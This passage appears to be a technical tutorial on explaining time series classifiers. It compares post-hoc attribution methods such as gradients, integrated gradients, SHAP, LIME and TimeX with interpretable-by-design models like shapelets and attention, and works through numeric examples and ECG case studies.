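# Post-hoc and ante-hoc interpretability: attention, SAX and shapelet models for time series

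## What post-hoc and ante-hoc interpretability mean

Time series classification assigns a class label to a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as a heartbeat trace or the readings of a factory sensor. Many of the models that do this well are deep neural networks, which people call black boxes because a person cannot follow their computation from their parts. There are two ways to learn how a model arrived at a label. A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to describe the model's behaviour after training. Ante-hoc interpretability, or interpretability by design, comes from the model's own structure and needs no separate explainer.

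Suppose a doctor wants a program to label an electrocardiogram (ECG), a record of the heart's electrical activity over time, as normal or ischaemic, meaning that the heart muscle is short of blood. Strodthoff and Strodthoff (2018) trained a group of convolutional networks for a similar task in *Detecting and interpreting myocardial infarction using fully convolutional neural networks*. These networks slide small learned filters along a signal. The data were ECGs from 52 healthy people and 127 patients with myocardial infarction, in which a blocked artery deprives part of the heart muscle of blood. In cross-validation, the networks correctly identified 93.3% of the infarctions and 89.7% of the healthy records.

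The two researchers then applied an attribution method to the trained networks, which scores each time point or segment by how much it contributed to a prediction. These scores are usually shown as a heat map over the original trace, with some stretches coloured strongly and the rest left pale. Cardiologists look for signs such as ST elevation, a raised stretch of the trace just after the main spike of the beat. A heat map can highlight that stretch, but the doctor has to guess whether the network reacted to its height, slope or timing.

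A model built to be readable would show the doctor a pattern that closely matches a stretch of the trace, and explain that it labels traces with that pattern ischaemic. To apply this rule, the program slides the pattern along the trace, finds the smallest distance between the pattern and any stretch of the same length, and labels the trace ischaemic if that distance is below a threshold. A cardiologist can look at the pattern and disagree with it, which is much harder to do with a patch of colour.

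### The data

Most research in this area uses two public collections of labelled time series. The UCR archive, from the University of California, Riverside, holds univariate series, which have one measurement at each moment. The UEA archive, from the University of East Anglia, holds multivariate series, which have several channels recorded together. In *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) report 128 datasets in the UCR archive and 30 in the UEA archive. Strodthoff and Strodthoff chose ECGs from another source because the UCR series are comparatively short and nearly all have a single channel.

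Researchers often z-normalise a series before comparing it with others. They subtract the series' own mean from every value and divide by its standard deviation:

z = (value − mean) / standard deviation

A z-normalised series has mean zero and standard deviation one. The series 2, 4, 6, 8 becomes roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34, and so does the series 20, 40, 60, 80. The purpose is to make traces with the same shape match, whatever their size. However, the vertical axis of a z-normalised ECG no longer shows millivolts, so a doctor cannot tell from it how far a segment has risen in absolute terms.

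ECG200, a small UCR dataset, comes z-normalised. *Accuracy Improvement for Fully Convolutional Networks via Selective Augmentation* (2021) describes it as 100 training and 100 test series, each a single heartbeat of 96 points, with the classes normal and myocardial infarction. ECG200 is a less suitable test bed for the doctor's problem than this description suggests, for a reason that appears only in the original source.

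### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticize researchers for often confusing the two, and they illustrate the difference with a hypothetical text classifier that shows a heat map over its input. The map highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the maps that highlight words and would make better decisions as a result, even though no map would contain any information about how the classifier reached its answer.

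Their more serious example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not describe how the model made the prediction. They think this may be the worst case, presumably because an explanation that looked wrong would make the judge cautious.

Strodthoff and Strodthoff report that signs recognised by cardiologists influenced the ECG networks' decisions. A heat map that highlights those signs is plausible, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard the match is not evidence that the map is faithful, because anyone who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the network. Testing faithfulness requires an intervention, such as erasing the highlighted stretch and checking whether the prediction changes.

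An explanation can also be perfectly faithful and still be wrong, as ECG200 shows. RDocumentation's *ecg200* page lists 133 normal heartbeats and 67 myocardial infarctions, and credits the data to a doctoral thesis, Olszewski's *Generalized Feature Extraction for Structural Pattern Recognition in Time-Series Data* (2001). The thesis gives the same counts but a different condition. Olszewski picked one recording at random from a database of 78, each from a single patient, and extracted a sample of normal beats and the beats showing the most common abnormality, which was supraventricular premature beats. These are early beats that start above the heart's lower chambers, and they are a disturbance of rhythm, not infarction or ischaemia.

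So a classifier may compute with exactly the pattern learned from ECG200, but a doctor who reads that pattern as a sign of infarction will still be mistaken, because it separates early beats from normal beats in one person. No method of explanation, built in or added later, corrects a wrong label, and a plausible medical explanation of the pattern may make the error harder to notice.

### One prediction or the whole model

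A local explanation, such as a heat map over one patient's trace, covers a single prediction. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a class or a dataset, for instance the pattern that marks ischaemic traces in general. According to Rojat, Puget and colleagues' (2021) survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, patients and clinicians mostly want local explanations, while developers who have to decide whether the model is sound want global ones.

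Local explanations can be combined into a global one. One team in the survey averaged its heat maps over all training samples of a class, which only makes sense if the important feature sits at about the same place in every series. *L2GTX* (2026) still describes global methods for time series classifiers as limited. It also points out that many local methods, borrowed from other kinds of data, treat time steps as independent features and so ignore their order. According to *CoLaX* (2026), research has since moved from scoring single points towards scoring whole subsequences.

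### Why a series is hard to read

Anyone can recognise a cat's ears highlighted in a photograph or understand highlighted words in a sentence, but a highlighted stretch of a curve has no obvious meaning. Rojat and colleagues attribute this to people being unused to seeing temporal data drawn as a line, even though they constantly encounter it in other forms, such as sound.

Peter and colleagues trained a network to tell female from male speakers, using 1,200 recordings of people saying the word "nine", and it made no errors on the test set. They then computed an attribution for one woman's recording and one man's. Over the raw sound wave, the scores were scattered across the peaks and troughs and were uninformative. Over frequencies, the highest scores fell into the usual pitch ranges of adult voices, about 165 to 255 hertz for women and 90 to 155 for men. Two recordings are only an illustration,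 but the network was evidently using something a person understands, which the ordinary heat map over the raw wave didn't show.

The ECG is an exception, at least for cardiologists. Its clinically important patterns have names and are visible in the raw trace, although some only make sense when several leads (the channels of an ECG) are read together. Much of the published work on explaining time series uses heartbeats as its example, and those examples are probably easier to read than most other time series would be.

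Software for explaining time series classifiers still consists mostly of methods that were not developed specifically for time series. Peter and colleagues found six maintained frameworks, which together contained 51 explanation methods. Of these, 16 were explicitly developed for time series, and one could explain in terms of frequency. Two of 52 measures for judging explanations were made for time series.

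### Two meanings of "ante-hoc"

The word "ante-hoc" has a loose and a strict meaning, and switching between them causes much confusion. Rojat and colleagues use the loose meaning, in which a method is ante-hoc if its explanation is embedded in the model's structure and available as soon as training ends. They explicitly include attention mechanisms. An attention weight is a non-negative number by which a network multiplies the representation of one input, and the weights over all inputs sum to one. The network already computes these weights, so anyone can plot them without running a separate explainer.

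Under this definition, a network with a million unreadable parameters is ante-hoc as long as it contains one readable row of numbers. The survey also quotes a stricter definition of an interpretable system, which most attention networks would not meet. It requires that a user can study how the inputs map mathematically to the outputs.

The strict meaning is closer to the second definition. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes ante-hoc methods as building a transparent model instead of a black box. Other papers use different terms. *ShapeX* (2025) uses "in-hoc" for interpretable by design, and *CoLaX* uses "intrinsic transparency".

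*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three notions of transparency that people tend to confuse.

*Simulatability* concerns the whole model. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. This depends on the model's size, so Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable. A very long rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

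*Decomposability* requires each part of a model (every input, parameter and calculation) to have an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model that uses heavily engineered features doesn't meet this requirement, even if its arithmetic is simple. Even intuitive parts can mislead. Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk in a linear model may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age or infancy.

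*Algorithmic transparency*, in Lipton's original sense, concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks.

*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) changed this last notion, taking algorithmic transparency to mean that the path from input to output is open to inspection. This definition covers prediction but not training. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) also arranges the notions as nested levels, so that a simulatable model must be decomposable too. Lipton's definitions don't require that. For example, a three-line formula over anonymous variables is simulatable because a person can easily work through it by hand, but it isn't decomposable because its parts have no intelligible meaning.

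### Three questions for any model

Lipton's notions give two practical tests for a supposedly interpretable classifier, one about meaning and one about size. Many time series models are hybrids, with a readable component inside an unreadable network, so a third test is needed.

- Are the readable parts what produces the output?
- Do they mean something to a person?
- Are they few enough to follow?

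Shapelets alone do not make a method ante-hoc, because it may not use them to produce its output. *Interpretable Time-series Classification on Few-shot Samples* (Tang, Liu and Long, 2020) presents a network that provides shapelets, short patterns whose best-match distance to a series helps tell classes apart. The classifier first turns each series into counts of symbolic "words" computed from its frequencies. A learned layer maps the counts to a point, and the series gets the label of the class whose average point is nearest. Only after training does the method select shapelets. It takes the real series closest to each class average, cuts it into subsequences, and keeps the one whose distance to the training series best separates that class from the rest. The distance from this shapelet to a new series plays no role in the new series' label. The shapelet may describe the class very well,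 but the classifier could assign a label that the shapelet does not support, so it is a post-hoc explanation in the strict sense. *ShapeX* explicitly uses shapelets this way, in an explainer for models that other people have already trained.

Whether a pattern in a time series has meaning depends on who reads it and how the series is represented. A cardiologist can name a bump in an ECG, but the same bump in a sound wave has no name. Z-normalisation removes the units, and averaging a series into coarse segments may remove the detail an expert would look for.

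*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* observes that a very large set of rules is hard for a person to understand, even if each rule is simple. Lipton adds that in a decision tree, the path one case follows may be short even when the whole tree is huge. A classifier with several hundred patterns might therefore explain a single heartbeat in a few steps and still be too large for a person to audit.

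### How often anyone checked

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs proof. They are responding to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues for using such models instead of post-hoc explanation, and they cite attention, whose value as an explanation was already disputed. They think these models should face the same faithfulness tests as post-hoc methods.

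The main table in the survey by Rojat and colleagues lists 31 methods and records for each whether its creators evaluated the explanations. SAX, or symbolic aggregate approximation, averages a series over equal segments and replaces each average with a letter. Prototype methods compare a series with typical examples, and fuzzy logic uses rules that can be partly true.

| Type of method | Methods listed | Explanations evaluated |
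|---|---|---|
| Ante-hoc, attention | 10 | 1 |
| Ante-hoc, SAX | 2 | 0 |
| Ante-hoc, shapelets | 3 | 0 |
| Ante-hoc, prototypes or fuzzy logic | 3 | 2 |
| **All ante-hoc** | **18** | **3** |
| **All post-hoc** | **13** | **9** |

The post-hoc figure is probably too high. Elsewhere in the survey, Rojat and colleagues write that three of those nine performed no evaluation, which would leave six of 13. In some of the evaluations, experts only judged whether the result looked right, which measures plausibility. For the single attention method with a "yes", the survey lists a quantitative evaluation in one table and an expert assessment in another.

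None of this changes the direction of the gap. Researchers seem to have felt no need to evaluate explanations built into a model, though they expect to be asked whether an explanation added to a black box is any good. But the table covers only a few methods and dates from 2021, so it leaves out anything tested since.

In another column, Rojat and colleagues recorded the intended audience for each method. For all 15 attention, SAX and shapelet methods, they listed only developers, not doctors or other end users.

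## How a trained time series classifier is explained after the fact

Post-hoc methods take a trained classifier and a time series, and most return an attribution. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) groups these methods by how they compute the attribution. Some work backwards through the network from its output, some change the input and record how the output changes, and some fit a simpler model to the network's predictions.

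In the formulas below, x is a series with values x₁, x₂ and so on, and f(x) is the network's score for one class. The score may be a probability or a logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability.

### Gradients

The gradient at a time point is the rate at which the score changes when that one value changes slightly. Computing it requires access to the inside of the network. Gradient times input multiplies the rate by the value itself:

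score of point t = xₜ × ∂f/∂xₜ

In a linear model, the score's rate of change with respect to a time point is that point's coefficient, so multiplying the rate by the point's value gives exactly what the point adds to the score. For a deep network, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the value went to zero. The estimate assumes that the slope at the current value stays constant, so it is inaccurate where the function curves.

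Suppose a network's score depends on the heights of two peaks, and either peak is enough for the full score:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

When both peaks have height 1, the sum is 2 and the score is 1. Slightly changing either peak's height leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero. Gradient times input therefore gives each peak zero, as if neither mattered, although removing both would lower the score to 0.

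Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a one-variable version of this function to show what is wrong with plain gradients. Their alternative, integrated gradients, needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of a signal. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

score of point t = (xₜ − x′ₜ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xₜ dα

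With the baseline (0, 0), the two peaks grow together from 0 to 1. The gradient for each is 1 until both reach half height and 0 after that, so its average is 0.5. Each peak therefore scores (1 − 0) × 0.5 = 0.5. The scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, here 1 − 0 = 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and prove that it holds in general. In practice, the method takes between 20 and 300 runs of the network.

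*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduces DeepLIFT, another way to avoid the zero-gradient problem. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back through the layers. Sundararajan and colleagues object that it can produce different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

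### Class activation mapping

Class activation mapping works only on a convolutional network with a particular ending. The last convolutional layer produces one curve per filter, Aₖ(t), which records how strongly filter k responds at each position. A global average pooling layer then reduces each curve to its mean over time, and a final linear layer adds up the means with one weight per filter and class:

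logit = b + Σₖ wₖ × (mean of Aₖ over time)

Since averaging and weighting are both linear, their order doesn't matter. Weighting the curves first gives a score for every position:

map(t) = Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(t)

If two filters have weights 2 and −1 and respond with 3 and 1 at some position, the map's value there is 5. The logit equals the mean of the whole map plus the constant b.

Without the pooling layer, there is usually a separate weight for each filter at each position, and the formula no longer applies. A variant called Grad-CAM uses averaged gradients in place of the weights, and *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (2023) notes that it works directly on time series. According to *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021), researchers conventionally use the last convolutional layer because they expect it to combine meaningful features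 with usable information about location. But each position in that layer depends on a whole window of the input, so a bright spot refers to a stretch of the series rather than a single point, and it doesn't show what the filters detect.

### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Occlusion needs no access to the network's internals. It replaces a segment with something uninformative, such as zeros or the segment's mean, and runs the classifier again:

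score of a segment = f(x) − f(x with the segment replaced)

In the example with two peaks, removing one leaves f(0, 1) = 1, so each peak again scores zero. Removing both lowers f from 1 to 0. Finding such a case requires trying combinations of segments, as LIME and SHAP do.

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. As *TS-MULE* (2021) describes it for series, the method first cuts the series into segments and produces many altered copies, each with a random selection of segments replaced. It runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a linear model g that predicts the classifier's output from a list z′ of ones and zeros, where 1 means that a segment was kept. In the notation of *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), z is an altered copy and π(z) a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. The fit minimises

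Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

and LIME returns the coefficients of g, one per segment.

SHAP, or Shapley additive explanations, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let v(J) be the classifier's output when only the segments in the set J keep their real values. With d segments, the score of segment j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × ( v(J with j) − v(J) )

where the sum runs over all sets J that leave out j. This amounts to adding the segments one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change that segment j makes.

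The number of feature sets doubles with each extra feature. A heartbeat treated as 96 separate points has about 8 × 10²⁸ sets, while one divided into ten segments has 1,024. Even with ten segments, most software samples only some of the possible feature orders.

A photograph can often be cut into recognisable objects, but *TS-MULE* points out that there is no general way to do this for a time series. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, compared eight segmentation methods on five datasets and four classifiers. Cutting into equal lengths usually worked at least as well as the elaborate algorithms, and the number of segments mattered more than the method. They also divided each segment's score by its length before assigning it to the points, which improved the results in the vast majority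 of cases. Without this step, every point in a 30-point segment that scores 0.6 also gets 0.6, so the points' scores add up to 18 instead of 0.6. *ShapeX* avoids arbitrary cuts by computing SHAP scores for the stretches that match learned shapelets.

The table shows the results of applying all these methods to the two peaks at height 1, with zero as the replacement value. The right-hand column uses a second function, for which both peaks are necessary. For LIME, all four combinations of peaks have equal weight.

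| Method | Either peak suffices: min(1, x₁ + x₂) | Both peaks needed: x₁ × x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Occluding one peak | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| SHAP | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| LIME | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME assign importance to both peaks, but their attributions are the same for two opposite rules. A doctor who suspects that one peak is an artefact of a loose electrode may want to know whether the label would stay the same without it. Occlusion gives the correct answer in both columns, even though its zeros on the left look like a failure.

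Integrated gradients and SHAP don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), where integrated gradients credits only x₁ and the Shapley rule splits the credit equally. They call the choice of method somewhat subjective.

### Training a network to explain: TimeX and TimeX++

The methods described so far compute each series' explanation from scratch. *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency* (Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023) introduces TimeX, which trains an explainer once for a given classifier. TimeX has three steps.

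1. A generator network reads a series and outputs, for every time point and channel, a probability of keeping that value. These probabilities are the explanation.
2. TimeX turns the probabilities into a mask of ones and zeros. It hides the values marked zero, either by blocking the network's attention to them or by replacing them with random values typical of that time point and channel.
3. A copy of the classifier's encoder, the part that turns a series into an internal representation, receives the masked series. Training adjusts the copy and the generator together.

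The training objective rewards the copy for behaving like the original. If the original represents two series as similar, the copy should represent their masked versions as similar, and the relations between the copy's predictions should match those between the original's. Other terms in the objective favour masks that keep only a limited part of the series, in connected stretches of time. TimeX also learns "landmarks", typical explanations around which similar ones cluster.

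The mask has to be binary because a partly masked value in a series is a different value. Suppose the classifier responds to the highest point. A peak of height 10 with a mask value of 0.5 becomes 5, and a neighbour of height 2 with a mask value of 0.9 becomes 1.8. The peak still decides the label, but its lower mask value makes it look less important than the neighbour.

*TimeX++* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identifies two faults in TimeX's design. First, TimeX needs the original network's architecture and parameters, which the owner may not release. Second, the copy is trained on masked series, so the generator can encode the label in them, for example as unusually large values, without the mask showing anything a person would call a reason.

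TimeX++ leaves the original classifier unchanged and sends it an altered series. A second small network generates this complete new series from the original series and the mask. The network is trained so that the new series resembles the real data, stays close to the masked version, and gets the same prediction as the original series. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) extends the method to counterfactual explanations, which change a series so that the classifier gives it another label.

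Both teams tested their explainers on ECGs with irregular rhythms and treated the QRS complex, the main spike of each beat, as the correct answer. On a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect, integrated gradients scored 0.418, TimeX 0.472 and TimeX++ 0.660. Arrhythmias can be detected from the QRS complex, but nobody established that the network detects them there, so part of the improvement may be in plausibility. The TimeX++ score also depends heavily on the term that keeps the new series close to the masked one, and drops to 0.152 without it. In *TimeSAE*, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) argue that the series TimeX++ generates can still fall outside the range of real data.

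### Baselines, strange inputs and neighbouring points

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for object recognition. Time series have no equivalent baseline. A flat line at zero looks like a stopped heart on an ECG and means freezing in a Celsius temperature record, so it is not always neutral. Integrated gradients also multiplies by each point's distance from the baseline, so any point equal to the baseline scores zero, however much the network depends on it. In a z-normalised series with a baseline of zero, this happens wherever the curve crosses its mean.

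Papadeas and colleagues compared two baselines, all zeros and the average training series, and often found them equally good. One case where they clearly differed was a network that classifies stars by their brightness over time. There, the better baseline depended on how the test altered the series.

Replacing part of a series can also produce an input unlike anything in the training data. The network's output may then change because the input is unusual, and reveal little about the missing part. Integrated gradients has the same problem, though less obviously, because every intermediate input on the path from zero is a scaled-down copy of the series. If the network was trained only on z-normalised series, every training input had a standard deviation of one, but the input halfway along the path has a standard deviation of 0.5.

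LIME's random changes do similar damage. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) warns that independent noise breaks the dependence between neighbouring values. It also asks whether "local" should mean points close in time or moments with a similar past. With SHAP, both ways of filling in missing values have drawbacks, as Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*. Sampling the values can create unrealistic inputs, and using a fixed baseline explains only the deviation from that baseline. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues instead trained a forecasting model that accepts missing groups of inputs. Its error on German electricity demand was about 1% higher than an ordinary transformer's, and it produced an explanation in 0.6 seconds, where a standard SHAP program took 484. But the method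 requires training a new model, so it can't be used to explain an existing one.

Dependence between neighbouring time steps causes problems for attribution methods even when the scores are computed exactly. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) illustrates this with series of two values, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ is always δ times x₁. One forecasting model outputs βx₂, and another outputs βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁). The term in brackets is zero for every series that can occur, so the two models always make the same forecast. Yet all eight methods tested, including versions of SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, gave x₁ a non-zero score in the second model.

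The preprint counts this as a failure, but that is debatable. The second model does compute with x₁, which a developer who expects broken sensors would want to know, but someone interested only in normal operation would find the score misleading. Another score in the preprint is harder to defend. ShapTime, a version of SHAP for time series, gave x₁ a score of 1.27 in the first model, which doesn't use x₁ at all.

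### Time steps and channels

In 2020 researchers had little systematic evidence on how attribution methods performed on multivariate time series. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, created 70 synthetic datasets in which they knew where the useful information was. They generated random series with 50 channels and 50 time steps, chose a region, and usually added 1 to the values there for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They applied ten attribution methods to four types of network and reported results for networks with accuracy above 95%.

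The attribution methods mostly found the right time steps but not the right channels. When only one channel mattered at a time step, the maps marked nearly all 50 as important. The type of network affected the quality of the maps more than the attribution method did. For the LSTM, a common recurrent network, hiding the values marked as important did not reduce accuracy clearly more than hiding values at random.

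The maps improved when Ismail and colleagues rearranged the same data as an image or as one long univariate series, so the problem seems to come from having time and channels as separate dimensions. They could not explain why. The problem would not arise with a single-channel UCR dataset.

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores time steps and channels separately. It hides each time step in turn and measures how much the attribution map changes. For the time steps that matter, it does the same with each channel, then multiplies the two scores. Applied to plain gradients on a convolutional network, it raised the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. The best unmodified method shown for comparison reached 0.344 and 0.288. The rescaled maps were still poor, and computing them took much longer.

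The benchmark's creators acknowledge a limit. They knew where they had put the information, but a network may need only part of it, and a map that leaves out the rest is then correct.

### What TIMING changed

Later researchers developed methods specifically for time series, including TimeX++, and reported that these beat integrated gradients. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, argue that a common test was biased against integrated gradients. The test removes all the highest-scoring points at once and measures how far the prediction moves. If removing one point lowers a probability by 0.4 and removing another raises it by 0.4, both matter a great deal, but removing them together changes nothing. The test therefore favours methods whose top points all push the prediction in the same direction.

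Jang and colleagues tested explanation methods on a network that uses hospital records from the MIMIC-III database to predict whether a patient will die. They removed the points one at a time and added up the size of every change in the prediction. Integrated gradients scored 0.342 on this measure and TimeX++ scored 0.027. Integrated gradients still led, by 0.243 to 0.017, when the test replaced removed values with averages instead of zero. Zero is also the baseline for integrated gradients, so using it could have favored that method.

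TIMING modifies integrated gradients by keeping randomly chosen segments at their real values while scaling the rest of the series up from zero, then averaging over many such choices. The intermediate inputs stay closer to real data and break some of the usual links between past and present. On the hospital records, this raised the score only from 0.342 to 0.366, a gain about the size of the standard error. On a dataset of boiler faults, it roughly doubled the score, from 0.752 to 1.578. However, TIMING loses completeness, so its attribution scores no longer add up to a known total.

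TimeX++ did best at highlighting the QRS complex in the ECGs, but it did badly at finding values in the hospital records that move the prediction. These results don't strictly contradict each other because the tests measure different things, and the hospital test is closer to faithfulness. On one of TIMING's own synthetic datasets, two mask-based methods found the planted signal more completely than TIMING did but scored lower on the new measure, so the ranking of explainers depends on which of the two criteria matters more to the user.

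### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong," however good the method. If an explanation matched the original model everywhere, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation is therefore inaccurate for some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when it is wrong.

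Rudin also argues that an explanation can match a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model makes them. A model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record may be easy to imitate with a rule based on race, because race is correlated with both. The rule would reproduce most of the predictions, even though the model doesn't use race. Heat maps leave out what the network does with the highlighted part, such as the ST elevation in an ECG. In Rudin's example, the heat maps of a dog photograph for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

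The argument about perfect agreement applies best to explanations that are meant to stand in for the whole model. Many attributions are meant to do much less. If replacing a segment with its mean lowers the network's predicted probability of ischaemia from 0.9 to 0.4, that fully describes how the replacement affects the prediction. This may be all a developer needs to check whether the network depends on a burst of electrical noise. But it is risky to assume that the result holds for other patients.

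Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, work out when that step is justified. A user starts with some background knowledge, such as that the model is a decision tree, and sees one prediction. Many models fit this information. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down the labels that these models could give to other inputs.

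The common methods fail this test when the model's complexity is unlimited. The gradient at one point gives no information about a differentiable function elsewhere, because the function can bend arbitrarily sharply just beyond that point. SHAP scores are equally uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Gradients become informative when the function's slope and curvature are limited, and SHAP scores when the tree is shallow. The proofs concern tabular data, but a series of fixed length is also a list of numbers, so the result for gradients should apply to time series too.

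This lets Rudin's critics respond by supplying a guarantee of the model's stability along with the explanation, but it also supports much of her argument. Günther and colleagues suspect that only functions that are already simple can have useful local explanations for every input. They think this limitation may matter little for debugging and exploring data, but much more in legal or safety-critical settings, where people expect to rely on the explanation.

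### From the model to the world

Scientists often explain a model to learn about the thing it predicts. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that explaining a model does not necessarily teach them about that thing, even under ideal conditions. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens. Neither reliability nor faithfulness involves checking whether the model reaches its predictions through the same process that produces the outcomes.

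Suppose a network identifies infarctions without error, and a perfectly faithful attribution shows that it uses one stretch of the ECG. That stretch might reflect the blocked artery, or a drug that patients with blocked arteries take. A cardiologist would need knowledge of physiology or an experiment to tell which, because even a perfect attribution only shows what the network uses. Oh and Jin accept that such an explanation can suggest a hypothesis worth testing if outside evidence supports it. The same caution applies to a classifier that is interpretable by design, because a readable pattern still only describes what the model uses.

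## How attention weights are computed and read as an explanation

Rojat and colleagues count attention as ante-hoc because attention weights are part of the calculation that produces a prediction. *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (Kitada, 2023) lists attention under post-hoc explanation, next to gradients. Which label fits depends on what a weight does in the calculation.

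### Attention over a recurrent network

A recurrent network reads a series one step at a time. At step t it combines the new measurement xₜ with its summary of the earlier ones, the hidden state hₜ₋₁:

hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

The simplest recurrent classifier uses only the last hidden state, which must therefore hold everything relevant about the series. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that such a fixed-length summary was a bottleneck in translation, so they let the network use all the hidden states, with a new set of weights for each word it produced. When the network translated "European Economic Area" into French, it put most of the weight for "zone" on "Area", which a bilingual reader can confirm is right. A classifier produces one label and one row of weights, and readers usually can't check those weights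 in the same way.

For a classifier, the calculation has four steps.

1. A small learned function gives each hidden state a score, eₜ = vᵀ tanh(W hₜ + a).
2. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σₛ exp(eₛ).
3. The network adds up the weighted hidden states, c = Σₜ αₜ hₜ.
4. A linear layer turns the sum into a logit, u · c + b.

Suppose a series has three time steps with scores 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Because steps 3 and 4 of the computation are linear, the logit is b plus the sum of αₜ × (u · hₜ), where u · hₜ is how much a hidden state changes the logit per unit of weight. If these values are 0.1, −2 and 1, and b is zero, the logit is about −0.33.

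| Time step | Weight | Push per unit of weight | Contribution to the logit | Logit without this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 | −1.19 |
| 2 | 0.245 | −2 | −0.489 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.090 | −0.46 |

A heat map of the weights would colour the first step most strongly, although it contributes least. The second step accounts for most of the logit and counts against the class, but attention weights can't show a negative contribution because they are never negative. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) gives a real example from a sentiment classifier. The attention weights ranked "popular" as the most important word, and all the other methods disagreed. Only LIME and gradient times input showed that another word, "questionable", had a negative contribution.

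The last column shows how the logit changes when one hidden state is left out and the softmax is applied to the other two. Leaving out the first step changes the logit most, because most of its weight passes to the second step. A heavily weighted step that carries almost no information about the class can therefore still have a large effect on the logit by taking weight away from the other steps. A step's contribution to the logit is different from the effect of removing it, and neither can be determined from the attention weight alone.

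Some researchers now choose not to use attention weights as an explanation. *Short-Term Solar Proton Event Prediction with Energetic Electrons* (2026) compares how well a transformer and another type of model predict bursts of protons from the sun. Instead of using attention weights, it measures the importance of a group of input channels by swapping their whole series between samples, which leaves each series intact but breaks its link with the outcome.

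### Self-attention

The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation, has no recurrence. Every time step starts as a vector that combines the input with an encoding of its position. Three learned matrices turn this vector into a query q, a key k and a value v. To update step i, the network compares its query with the key of every step j:

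score = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

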